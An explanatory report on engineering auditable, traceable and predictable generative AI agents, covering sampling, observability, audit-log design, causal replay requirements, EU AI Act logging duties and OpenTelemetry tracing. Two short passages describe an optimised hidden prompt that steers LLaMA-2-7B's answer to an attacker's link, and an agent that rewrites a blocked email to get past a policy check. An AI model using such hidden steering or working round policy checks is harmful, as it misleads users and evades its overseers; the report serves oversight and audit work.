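# Engineering methods for auditable, traceable and predictable generative AI behaviour

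## What it means to audit, trace and predict a generative system

Auditability, traceability and predictability are engineering properties of software. A payroll program has all three with little extra work, because it does the same thing whenever it gets the same data, and a programmer can find the line of code behind a wrong payslip. These properties are harder to achieve in a generative system, which consists of a generative model together with its prompts, document search, tools, filters and the machines that run it. The system's output depends partly on chance, and the link between input and output lies in billions of learned numbers that nobody can read like code. If the system issues payments or edits files, someone will eventually need to establish what it did and why, and it helps to know beforehand how often it goes wrong.

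### From a prompt to a sampled token

A language model works on tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of entries long. From the tokens it already has, which make up its context, the model computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

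Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this through for a toy customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. (A real tokenizer would split these names into smaller pieces.)

| Next token | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1.0 | At T = 2.0 |
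|---|---|---|---|
| lookup_order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate_case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask_clarify | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny_request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The scores are the same in every column. A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high temperature spreads it more evenly across the tokens.

The software then chooses a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one, so it involves no chance. Sampling assigns each token a segment of the line from 0 to 1, as long as its probability, then draws a random number and takes the token whose segment contains it. At temperature 1.0, `lookup_order` covers 0 to 0.637 and `escalate_case` covers 0.637 to 0.839, so a draw of 0.70 selects `escalate_case`. At temperature 0.5, the segment for `lookup_order` is longer, and the same draw selects `lookup_order`. The software appends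 the chosen token to the context and repeats the computation for the next one.

The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm that produces a random-looking sequence from a starting number called the seed. Two copies of a model with the same weights, context, settings and seed will choose the same tokens if the arithmetic also gives the same results. On a shared commercial server, the results may differ slightly between runs, so identical requests can produce different outputs even under greedy decoding.

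Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations twenty tokens long. Predicting the exact text is therefore rarely a sensible goal, and people usually try to predict some property of the output instead, such as whether an amount is correct.

### Agents, runs and steps

An agent is a generative system that chooses and carries out actions through tools over several steps. The model writes short structured text naming a tool and its arguments. Ordinary software parses that text, runs the tool and puts the result into the context for the next model call. Retrieval, which searches documents, and memory, which holds what the agent stored earlier, also add to the context. A run is one execution from request to final result, and a step is any model call, tool call, retrieval or memory access within it.

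A different token in a chatbot's output often changes only the wording, but in an agent loop it can lead to a call to `escalate_case` where another run called `lookup_order`. The tool then returns something else, so the next model call starts from a different context and the rest of the run differs too. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects customers whose status is "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. The difference in text is trivial, but the two queries can return different customers. Fixing the seed does not guarantee identical runs, because a web page or database row can change between them.

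In this invented example, a customer writes to a retailer's refund agent to return an opened camera that cost her 480 euros. Under current policy, the retailer refunds two thirds of the price of opened goods, so it owes her 320 euros. The agent searches the policy documents and retrieves last year's version, which allowed a full refund. It reads the order from the database, and a model call calculates a refund of 480 euros. The agent submits this figure to an automatic check, which passes it because the check only tests whether the refund exceeds the price paid. The agent then pays the customer 160 euros too much, even though every tool worked as its programmers intended and every call returned a success code.

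A generative system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for someone else to establish what happened, check it against a rule and assign responsibility. It is traceable if someone can follow an outcome back to the steps, components, data or people that produced it. Its predictability is how well someone can forecast what it will do, and how often, on inputs not yet seen, with a stated and tested error.

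### Observability in control theory and in software

Engineers usually investigate what happened through observability, a term with two meanings. Rudolf Kálmán coined it in 1960 for mathematical control systems. O'Reilly's *What Is Observability?* explains that, in his sense, it measures how well one can infer a system's internal states from its external outputs. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) describes this as whether an observer who sees only the inputs and outputs over a finite time can determine the system's initial internal state.

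Whether an observer can recover a language model's state depends on what the observer can see. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) treats a model as a dynamical system whose state is the window of recent tokens. If all of that text is visible, an observer can recover the state almost trivially, because the state is the text. The text and the weights together determine the activations inside the network. The proof assumes that the model feeds discrete tokens back to itself. For models that feed back continuous vectors instead, the paper constructs cases in which no observer can recover the state.

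The result also fails when there are hidden instructions. Providers commonly place a system prompt, which the user does not see, before the user's own prompt. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B with 100 different hidden prompts of one token each and compared up to 100 tokens of output. The largest group of hidden prompts that led to identical output made up about 35 per cent of the total for GPT-2 and 20 per cent for LLaMA-2-7B. These are old models, and a single token is a weak instruction, so the percentages probably do not carry over to the long system prompts of commercial products. In a more worrying demonstration, the researchers optimised a hidden prompt, made of arbitrary vectors rather than words, so that LLaMA-2-7B's answer matched the harmless version until it sent the reader to a link chosen by the attacker.

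The software sense of observability is looser and more practical. O'Reilly, whose authors also sell observability tools, calls a system observable if engineers can understand any state it gets into, however strange, without shipping new code to investigate. To do this, they use telemetry, the data that a running system emits. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that supplies common formats for such data, distinguishes logs, spans and traces. A log is a timestamped message, a span covers one operation, and a trace joins the spans of a single request. Logs on their own usually lack context, such as where in the program a call came from. A log could show that 480 euros left the account, but it would take a trace to link that to the retrieval, the order, the calculation and the check. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), engineers working on agents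 typically record every model call, tool call, memory read or write and decision branch, and link each action to whatever led to it.

Logs can make a system observable in the software sense, but they make it observable in Kálmán's sense only if they hold the complete context of a model call, including the system prompt, and the investigator has the exact weights and can repeat the arithmetic. Few customers of a commercial model are in that position. An investigator who did recover the internal state would still have to interpret a very large table of numbers.

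Even the looser standard is harder to reach with agents than with ordinary web services. Conventional monitoring treats a success code as a sign of health, but *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that such a code is no evidence of correctness, as the camera refund illustrates. The same paper describes failures that appear long after their cause. An out-of-date memory entry at step 3 may do no visible harm until step 18, and standard spans do not record how fresh a memory was. According to *Agent System Operations* (2026), the metrics, logs and traces that agent systems now emit are often unreliable or incomplete. The paper proposes adding periodic checkpoints of the agent's memory and environment, as well as data from inside the model, which can give finer-grained evidence than inputs and outputs alone. In *How observability is adjusting to generative AI*, an article for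 IBM, which sells observability tools, Badman accepts that telemetry can detect personal data in an answer but cannot explain why the model included it.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

A trace that satisfies the retailer's own engineers may not satisfy a regulator or a customer's lawyer. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing, which people tend to use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can tell whether the system followed the rules and who or what was responsible for any violation. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is the work of reconstructing the system's behaviour, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility.

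The distinction matters because a retailer may hire excellent auditors but give them no evidence to examine, or keep excellent evidence that nobody examines. Nian and colleagues argue that accountability is impossible without auditability, which they divide into five dimensions, ranging from whether actions can be recovered from the record to whether anyone could have altered it. They consider observability insufficient because it lets an operator know that something happened, whereas an audit needs a record good enough to establish what happened, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible.

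Nian and colleagues argue that better models will not make all this less important, because many agent failures come from changing services, tools, human approvals and the way components fit together, rather than from the model. Their position paper does not measure this, but the camera refund fits the argument well. The model applied the policy it had been given. A more capable or better-behaved model might or might not have noticed the date on the document, and the retailer would need the evidence either way.

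### Causes and forecasts

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows that the question "What caused it?" can have two answers, even in a system simple enough to solve by hand. Mahale built a four-step chain in which a retrieval feeds a tool call that writes the result, and the other two steps have no influence. He then applied two rules for finding the cause. The first looks for the point where the outcome became inevitable, and it picked the tool call in all 60 simulated runs. The second looks for the step whose own action made the most difference, and it picked the retrieval in 52 of them. Mahale regards both answers as defensible, so anyone who reports a cause has to state which question they asked. In the camera case, a manager who wants to find the last point at which someone could have stopped the payment should look at the payment and the check before it, while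 one who wants to prevent a repeat should look at the search that returned last year's policy.

Forecasting faces in the other direction. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contrasts explaining a delivery robot's failure afterwards with anticipating it beforehand, and argues that the latter deserves more attention than it gets. What one forecasts is some measurable indicator of success or safety. The paper defines the unpredictability of a system as the smallest expected penalty that any forecaster from a given family F can achieve:

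Q = min over p̂ in F of E[ S(p̂, v) ]

In this formula, p̂ is the forecast probability, v is what happened, and S is a scoring rule that penalises the distance between them. Predictability under this definition depends on the forecaster, so the same system can become more predictable with more data, more computing power or a better method.

An example in the paper shows why an average success rate is not enough. Six imaginary self-driving systems each succeed on 62.5 per cent of journeys. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is, another's depend on fog, and those of two more depend on both. A simple formula can predict these four systems' failures well, so a passenger could decline the dangerous trips. The other two systems' failures follow no pattern that such formulas can capture. *PredictaBoard* (2025) builds on this idea with "assessors", programs that estimate the probability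 that a model's answer to each input will be valid.

Some uncertainty remains whatever the method. If an event has a true probability of 0.7 and the forecaster knows it, the average squared error is still 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21, while a forecaster who predicted every individual outcome perfectly would score zero. A system that always fails is perfectly predictable, so predictability does not measure quality. The paper therefore recommends that developers weigh it together with performance.

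A system can therefore have one of these properties and lack the others. The retailer could keep a flawless record of every refund and still be unable to predict which of tomorrow's requests will go wrong. If its agent overpaid two refunds in every hundred each month, the finance department could budget for the errors quite accurately, even if nobody could explain why a particular customer received 480 euros. An engineer could find the cause of the camera refund error by rerunning the request with the current policy and getting 320 euros. But if any colleague could have edited the database the engineer used, the finding would be poor evidence in a dispute.

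Auditing, tracing and prediction all draw on records of past runs. Mahale stresses that a causal effect is a contrast with a run that actually took place. What the provider recorded therefore limits which causes anyone can later estimate. Forecasts, too, usually rest on past runs whose outcomes somebody has checked. If the retailer's record shows only that the agent consulted "the refund policy", without the version, it omits the most useful fact about the camera refund.

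## Deciding what the log must contain

The retailer could have added a policy version to each retrieval entry with almost no effort if someone had thought of it before the camera refund. A log therefore needs a specification, and the natural way to write one is to list the questions investigators will ask, then work back to the fields needed to answer them. Nian and colleagues start with an auditor who must decide whether an agent broke a rule, while Mahale starts with an investigator who wants to know which step caused an outcome, and they end up with rather different lists of fields.

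### Working back from an auditor's verdict

For Nian and colleagues, an audit should end in a verdict with five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν is "comply" or "violate" under a stated policy, r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is whatever protects the record from alteration. Each part needs its own kind of evidence, so auditability has five dimensions, each with two metrics.

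| Dimension | Auditor's question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage rate: share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all. Record fidelity: average share of the necessary fields that survive for each of those actions |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage: share of the run's phases visible in the record. Gap burden: number of steps, or amount of time, in the missing phases |
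| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Structural policy decidability rate: share of rules that the record can settle. Audit detection latency: time from a violation until the record can reveal it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness: share of actions with a full chain back to whoever started them. Attribution chain depth: average number of links recovered |
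| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Integrity strength: a four-level scale. Verification cost: time needed to check the whole record |

The relevant actions are those that a policy might govern, such as tool calls, database queries, file operations, approvals and handovers between agents. A log can have perfect coverage but a fidelity close to zero, for example if it records every database call but leaves out the query and the result.

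Lifecycle coverage concerns phases of a run, such as retries, fallbacks and approvals, that a list of successful actions tends to omit. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log contains both actions, but it does not show that a policy check blocked the agent's first attempt, that the agent changed the text and tried again, or that a person approved the second version. Without those phases, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary email from a successful attempt to get round the rules. The gap burden is included because a record that covers 90 per cent of phases may have missed one step or a thousand.

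Responsibility for an action often spans several components. One agent may delegate a task to another, which picks a third-party skill that calls an outside service. If the log holds only the last call, the auditor can see what executed the action but not who asked for it. Protection of the log's integrity ranges from none, to records that accept only additions, to entries linked by cryptographic hashes and certified by digital signatures.

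The other four dimensions depend on integrity, because an auditor can't rely on a record that someone may have edited. Policy checks also depend on the log recording the actions and phases to be checked. Nian and colleagues considered adding a sixth dimension but decided that the candidates either reduce to the existing five or, like privacy, limit how one may collect evidence. Their argument is informal and does not prove that the five are complete.

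### One missing field

Suppose the retailer has four rules for refunds:

- The refund must not exceed the price paid.
- The money must go back to the card that paid.
- The agent must apply the policy in force that day.
- A member of staff must approve any refund above 400 euros before the agent pays it.

Suppose also that the log has entries for the policy search, the order query, the automatic check and the payment, but staff approve refunds on a separate dashboard that writes nothing to the log. An auditor asks whether the 480-euro camera refund broke the approval rule. She cannot answer "comply", because no entry shows an approval, or "violate", because a clerk may have approved the refund on the dashboard. The rule is undecidable from this record, which Nian and colleagues write as ⊥ and treat as a third possible result of every policy check.

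They state the general point as a proposition. Let F_π be the set of fields that policy π needs, and let S_π be the steps whose entries could supply them. If some field in F_π appears in none of the record L's entries for the steps in S_π, then π(L) = ⊥. This follows because deciding π requires recovering every field in F_π from those entries. For the approval rule, F_π contains the amount, the time of payment, the approver and the time of approval, and S_π contains the payment and approval steps. The refund log has the amount and the time of payment but lacks the approver and the time of approval, so the rule cannot be decided from it.

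The proof does not depend on the number of logged events, so an auditor could no more check the approval rule from ten million refunds recorded in this format than from one. Nian and colleagues say that the result is not deep, but it means that a log's volume is a poor measure of whether it can support an audit.

The proposition is slightly too strong for conditional rules, because it treats every required field as necessary in every case. The amount alone shows that a refund of 90 euros satisfies the approval rule, whether or not anyone approved it. If the log lacks the approval field, the rule cannot be checked for refunds above 400 euros, the ones the retailer was worried about, but it can still be checked for the rest.

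Adding an approver field would not fully solve the problem, because a blank could mean either that nobody approved the refund or that the software failed to record the approval. Similarly, a gap in the log can mean that a phase never happened or that nobody logged it. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase, but regard the measurement problem as open. The retailer could make the payment step record either the approver's identity and the time or the words "approval not requested", and then treat a blank as a fault.

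This log scores differently on the three metrics. Suppose a clerk did approve the camera refund, so the run contained five relevant actions and the log recorded four. Action coverage is then 4/5, or 0.8. If each logged action needs four fields and the only gap is one action's policy version, record fidelity is (0.75 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4, or about 0.94. Only two of the four rules can be checked from the log, because one needs the missing version and another needs the missing approval, so the decidability rate is 0.5. Fidelity counts every field equally, so losing the policy version lowers it by only about 0.06, even though that field would have explained the overpayment.

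An auditor with only the log could not have calculated the 0.8, because the denominator includes an action the log missed. Coverage is therefore best measured in rehearsals, where engineers know what the agent did and can compare it with the log. Decidability is more useful at the design stage. Before the agent handles any requests, the retailer can write down its rules, list the fields each one needs and compare them with the log's format. If the format has no place for a field, any rule that needs it will be undecidable, at least in the cases where that field matters.

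This method works for structural policies, which are rules that a program can check from recorded fields. It does not yet work for rules such as "do not disclose information that could identify the customer", where someone has to judge what the text reveals. Nian and colleagues count a run as auditable when seven of the ten metrics reach thresholds set by each operator, but they give no guidance on how high to set them. They also have not both measured all five dimensions on one deployed system and carried an audit through to a verdict.

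### Recording enough to replay a decision

A log that settles all four refund rules may still be useless for finding out which step caused the overpayment. To answer that, an investigator has to go back to a step, change it and see whether the outcome changes, which requires a good deal more information about the original run. Mahale worked out what a provider would need to record and sorted the result into four cumulative levels:

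- **L0:** technical documentation, plus logs at whatever level of detail the provider chooses.
- **L1:** an investigator can recover the steps behind a decision and put them in order (requirements R1 to R4).
- **L2:** an investigator can run a chosen step again with a different action, while keeping the chance events in the rest of the run as they were (R5 to R9).
- **L3:** the record supports a finding about causes that can withstand a hostile reader, including an account of its own uncertainty (R10 to R12).

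By Mahale's account, most observability products already deliver L1. Questions about causes need L2.

| | What to record | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Run identifier, step number and the earlier step whose output each step used | Without the order, there is no fixed history to replay from | Changes to the log format only |
| R2 | Type of each step | A replay can redo a model call freely, but not a tool call that affects the outside world | Format only |
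| R3 | Every step's inputs and outputs, or hashes of them with the content still retrievable | An investigator needs the original output to compare an alternative with | Storage grows with use |
| R4 | The rule that defines the outcome, with its version and hash, and with no model call in it | A model acting as judge would add its own variation to every measured effect | Format only |
| R5 | The key behind each random draw | The replay needs the same chance events as the original run | Free at design time, impossible to add later |
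| R6 | The model's probabilities at each draw | They let a replay stay as close as possible to the original run | The most expensive requirement |
| R7 | Model version, numerical precision, software versions, type of chip and whether results depend on other users' requests | A replay may differ because the machines changed, not the system | Format only |
| R8 | Each tool's declared side effects | A replay must refuse to repeat an unsafe action, and log the refusal | Format only |
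| R9 | What each tool read from outside the system, and when | Otherwise the replay compares two different worlds | Storage grows with use |
| R10 | The run's record, for as long as the documentation | The evidence may otherwise expire before anyone asks for it | A policy decision |
| R11 | A common key across companies, and who holds which part, unless one company answers for the whole run | No single company may hold the whole run | Needs other companies to cooperate |
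| R12 | The direction of each effect, and how often a ratio of effects was undefined | Ratios can mislead when two effects oppose each other | Format only |

In the camera case, R9 would have preserved last year's policy document and the time the agent read it. R8 would stop a replay from sending the customer another 480 euros. A suitable outcome rule for R4 would be the amount paid minus the amount owed, which ordinary code can compute.

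Under R5, the software derives each step's random numbers from a key made up of the run's identifier, the step's number and the number of the repetition. Sampling software usually takes random numbers in sequence from a generator, so the numbers a step receives depend on how many draws came before it. Suppose an investigator reruns the camera request with the current policy, and the model uses 30 tokens for its calculation where it originally used 34. With a sequential generator, every later step receives different random numbers. If the agent then does something new, the investigator cannot tell whether the policy or the changed random numbers were responsible. Under R5, the payment step gets the same numbers however long the calculation was.

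This adds no overhead if engineers build it in from the beginning, but they cannot add keys to runs that were made without them. Mahale therefore considers R5 the most important requirement to adopt early. R5 also preserves the chance events of the original run, which an investigator needs to interpret a step whose measured effect is exactly zero.

R6 requires a lot of storage. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, the full distribution takes up 100 kilobytes per generated token, so a 1,000-token answer would need about 100 megabytes. Mahale allows providers to keep a sufficient summary instead, and expects R6 to be the requirement they are most likely to negotiate down. Without R6, an investigator can still estimate causes, but with wider margins of error.

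A retailer that rents its model from another company may be unable to meet R5, R6 or much of R7, because the provider does the sampling and decides which probabilities to reveal. For many deployed agents, L2 would depend on providers offering features that their customers cannot build themselves.

Nobody has tried the specification on a live deployment, and no provider has attempted to conform to it. Mahale derived it from what his estimators need and reasoned out its costs without measuring them. He claims that a conforming record makes it possible to attribute an outcome to a cause, but doesn't say how accurate the attribution would be.

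A log could also meet all twelve requirements without showing the auditor whether a clerk approved the refund. R2 has types for model calls, tool calls, retrievals, memory access and branches, but none for a human decision, so the approval might be missing unless the provider logged it as a tool call. Equally, a log that was enough to check every refund rule might contain no random keys. An operator that needs answers to both kinds of question therefore has to combine the two lists.

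### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) makes some of this a legal requirement, mainly for systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as assessing creditworthiness and identifying people remotely from biometric data. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation. A bank's agent that scores loan applicants falls under Annex III, while a shop's refund agent falls under neither annex. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it.

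| Article | Duty | On whom | Start date for Annex III systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build in automatic logging | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| 18 | Keep technical documentation for ten years | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| 19 | Keep logs for at least six months | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| 26(6) | Keep logs for at least six months | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| 73(6) | Investigate serious incidents | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
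| 86 | Explain individual decisions on request | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs must provide a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. Mahale explains that the EU AI Act measures this traceability against three functions: identifying situations that may present a risk, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and helping deployers monitor its operation. He found that none of the provisions behind these functions requires a record of what individual components did. A bank's supplier could comply with Article 12 and still be unable to say which retrieval or model call led to a refusal.

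Remote biometric identification systems are the only class of system with a minimum list of what their logs must contain. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, they must log when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Credit scoring systems, for example, have no such list.

Engineers have begun to work out the details themselves. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends logging each inference, or use of the model, to find inputs that cause unwanted behaviour and to detect drift. It also recommends unique identifiers for datasets, including reference data. Such identifiers might have captured the outdated refund policy, but only if the engineers had counted policy documents as reference data.

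Providers must keep the technical documentation, which describes how the system works in general, for ten years. They must keep the logs, which show what it did on a particular day, for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). This duty covers only logs under the provider's control, and Article 26(6) limits the deployer's duty in the same way. When an agent relies on several companies' services, there may be no company that has to keep logs of the whole run. Banks keep their logs under existing financial rules, which were not designed for tracing the causes of an agent's decisions.

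These logging and retention duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. According to its preamble, standards and guidance were late, member states had been slow to set up the competent authorities, and keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs.

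Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if the design changes significantly after that. The preamble extends this to later copies of the same system. A loan agent launched in November 2027 might therefore never need an Article 12 log if its design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Few generative systems stay unchanged for long, so whether they remain exempt will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change.

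Articles 73 and 86 belong to a different chapter, and Mahale treats both as already in force. Article 73(6) requires a provider to investigate a serious incident after reporting it. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. This restriction protects the system as evidence but does not specify any record of what the system did.

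Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. The right applies from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*. The deployer must explain the role the system played in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Mahale points out that neither part covers how the system produced its output. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must also enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An applicant who learns only that a bank gave weight to an automated score would find that difficult.

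Mahale argues that the timetable leaves a gap of about sixteen months in which people can demand explanations and providers must investigate incidents, but nobody yet has to keep the logs that would help. The gap is real, but people's rights during it may be weaker than he suggests. Article 111(2) refers to the whole Act, and every system now in use reached the market before December 2027. Taken literally, the article would let a bank argue that Article 86 does not yet bind it either. The postponement also covers the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

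Technical standards could still supply the missing detail. A harmonised standard is a European standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a harmonised standard on logging, but specified only that it must "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 12". Mahale calls this circular because Article 12 leaves the log's contents open.

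The European draft, prEN 18229-1, was open for comment in a public enquiry until 20 August 2026. An international counterpart on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by June. In September, Mahale could find no harmonised standard under the Act with a published reference, so apparently no one could yet rely on the presumption. He had not been able to read prEN 18229-1, which may require the detail he finds missing from the law.

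### Who should choose the level of detail

There are decent reasons to let providers decide what to log. Systems differ too much for one list of fields to suit them all. The biometric list, for example, includes the database that produced a match, which is essential for a face search but meaningless for a loan agent. Lists also become outdated. Mahale searched the Act's provisions on documentation and record-keeping and found no mention of agents or orchestration, so a detailed list drafted at the same time might well have left out tool calls. His own alternative is untested, and imposing R6 on every lender in Europe would be rash before anyone has measured what it costs.

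Privacy is another reason to limit what the log contains. A complete record of a loan application contains the applicant's income, debts and correspondence, and under R10 it would be kept for ten years. Nian and colleagues accept that thorough audit records can conflict with EU privacy law's data minimisation principle. They suggest recording selectively, redacting, encrypting and storing hashed summaries, but do not establish which of these methods would preserve enough detail for an audit. Mahale has not analysed how long-term storage fits with privacy law.

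Leaving the choice to providers is a problem because they are choosing the evidence that others may later use against them. A supplier may omit the approval field by oversight, but the auditor still lacks it. Article 21(2) will let authorities demand the logs, but they will receive only what the provider decided to record. The applicant cannot discover that a field is missing until there is a dispute, and by then it is too late to add a random key or recover an old policy document.

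These objections to a compulsory list of fields are persuasive, but they are much weaker against a duty to state which questions an auditor must be able to answer from the log. A bank could then choose its own format and keep personal data to a minimum, as long as it showed that an auditor could use the log to decide "comply" or "violate" for each rule. An authority could check most of this on paper before anyone applied for a loan.

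## Recording a running system

The retailer's software has to collect the required fields while the agent works. The agent's code, the language model, the order database and the payment service run on different machines, often at different companies, and each writes its own log. Thousands of other requests are in progress at the same time, and the machines' clocks may disagree by more than a step takes, so the logs alone may not show which entries belong to the same request or in what order they occurred. Engineers of ordinary web services faced this problem long before agents existed and solved it with distributed tracing.

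### Spans, parents and trace identifiers

The first program to handle a request generates a long random number, the trace identifier. Every program that works on the request then opens a record, called a span, for each operation it performs. The span holds the trace identifier, its own identifier, the start time and the identifier of its parent, which is the span for the operation that started this one. When the operation ends, the program adds the end time, a status and any attributes, which are named values such as the name of a tool the program called.

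If the operation calls another service, the program sends both identifiers with the request, usually in an HTTP header:

`traceparent: 00-3f9a1c7e5d2b48609e1f7a4c8b6d2035-c41e09a7d2f85b36-01`

The four parts are the format version, the trace identifier, the calling span's identifier and a flag, which is 01 if the caller is recording this trace. The payment service copies the trace identifier into its own spans and lists the calling span as their parent. All the programs send their finished spans to one store, which can rebuild the run as a tree without comparing clocks.

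If a service ignores the header, its branch of the tree is missing or appears as a separate trace. The Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, therefore passes the identifiers to the agent's process and to every shell command the agent runs. When an agent delegates work to a subagent, the subagent's spans appear beneath the tool call that started it, so an investigator can see which agent requested the work.

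### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Distributed tracing does not standardize attribute names. If one team stores the model's name under `model` and another under `llm.name`, a query that uses one name misses the other team's spans. OpenTelemetry therefore maintains common attribute names for generative AI. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents.

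| Operation | Span name | Main attributes | Content, by opt-in only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | `chat` and the model's name | Provider, model requested, model that responded, temperature, seed, reason for stopping, token counts | System instructions, input messages, output messages, tool definitions |
| Agent invocation | `invoke_agent` and the agent's name | Agent's identifier and version, conversation, data source | The same four fields |
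| Tool call | `execute_tool` and the tool's name | Tool's name and type, identifier of the call, type of any error | Arguments and result |

The camera refund would produce a tree of twelve spans. The notes on the right are not part of the trace.

```
invoke_agent refund-agent
├── chat model-x                 asks for the refund policy
├── retrieval refund-policies    returns last year's version
├── chat model-x                 asks for the order
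├── execute_tool get_order       returns a price of 480 euros
│   └── SELECT orders            span from the database
├── chat model-x                 calculates 480 euros
├── execute_tool check_refund    passes the amount
├── chat model-x                 asks for the payment
├── execute_tool pay_refund      pays 480 euros
│   └── POST /refunds            span from the payment service
└── chat model-x                 writes to the customer
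```

With the default settings, the retailer would get twelve successful spans with their timings, model names and token counts. The trace would contain neither the 480 euros nor the policy, so an auditor couldn't even check that the refund did not exceed the price. OpenTelemetry makes recording messages opt-in because they are likely to contain personal data, and advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. Even with all content turned on, the trace would lack the token probabilities that Mahale asks for in R6, because the model-call span has no field for them.

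The data source field would identify the collection of refund policies but not which year's document the search returned, so engineers would have to add their own attribute for the version.

The standard names are still changing. In spring 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* listed them as "Development". The project then moved them to a separate repository, where Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found the same status and no official release as of 21 August. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), a monthly summary of the project's work, mentions no stable release up to October. Business Tech Navigator is therefore probably wrong to report that the project had released a stable specification, and OpenObserve, which sells observability software, is probably wrong to describe the core attributes as stable or nearly so.

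Renaming an attribute can cause errors that nobody notices. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.37 of the conventions replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a dashboard that searches for the old name will miss newer spans. An attribute can also hold different quantities under the same name. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, warns that token counts from different sources are not comparable. Under the conventions, a call that reads 4,500 tokens from a cache and 500 new ones has 5,000 input tokens, but software that copies a provider's count of new tokens only would record 500. Traces that will be read years later should be stored with the version of the conventions they follow.

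### Where to record

Engineers can record the most detail inside the agent's own software, where they can add any field they like. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation* (2026) reports that adding tracing to each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time, and that the work continues as the framework changes. The project has been testing whether AI agents can do much of this work. The agents write the code, a program called Weaver checks the resulting spans against the conventions, and engineers review the plan and the code.

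A provider can save its customers some of that effort. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced a public beta that exports every agent turn, model call and tool use to a store of the customer's choice. But a provider can record only what passes through its own systems, so the retailer would still have to trace its payment service itself.

The retailer could also record tool calls with a program that intercepts each one before it runs. Nian and colleagues describe such a program, Aegis, which allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Aegis records the tool's full arguments, its output and the decision, so a blocked call leaves an entry even though the tool never ran.

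Recording can fail unnoticed wherever it happens. By default, if Anthropic's Agent SDK cannot reach the telemetry store, it discards the data without reporting an error and the agent keeps running. The SDK exports traces every five seconds, so a process that is killed loses any traces it has not yet sent. Settings in a code repository can also turn off some of the recording, unless the organisation's managed settings prevent this. A missing span is therefore poor evidence that a step never happened. For payments, the retailer could make the software record each payment before making it and block the payment if recording fails, but this would delay refunds whenever the store is down.

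### How much to keep

Busy services often keep only a sample of their traces. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 refunds a day and overpays 200 of them. A random one per cent sample would contain about 100 traces, about two of them overpayments. That is enough to track average response times, but if the camera customer's refund is disputed, there is a 99 per cent chance that its trace was not kept.

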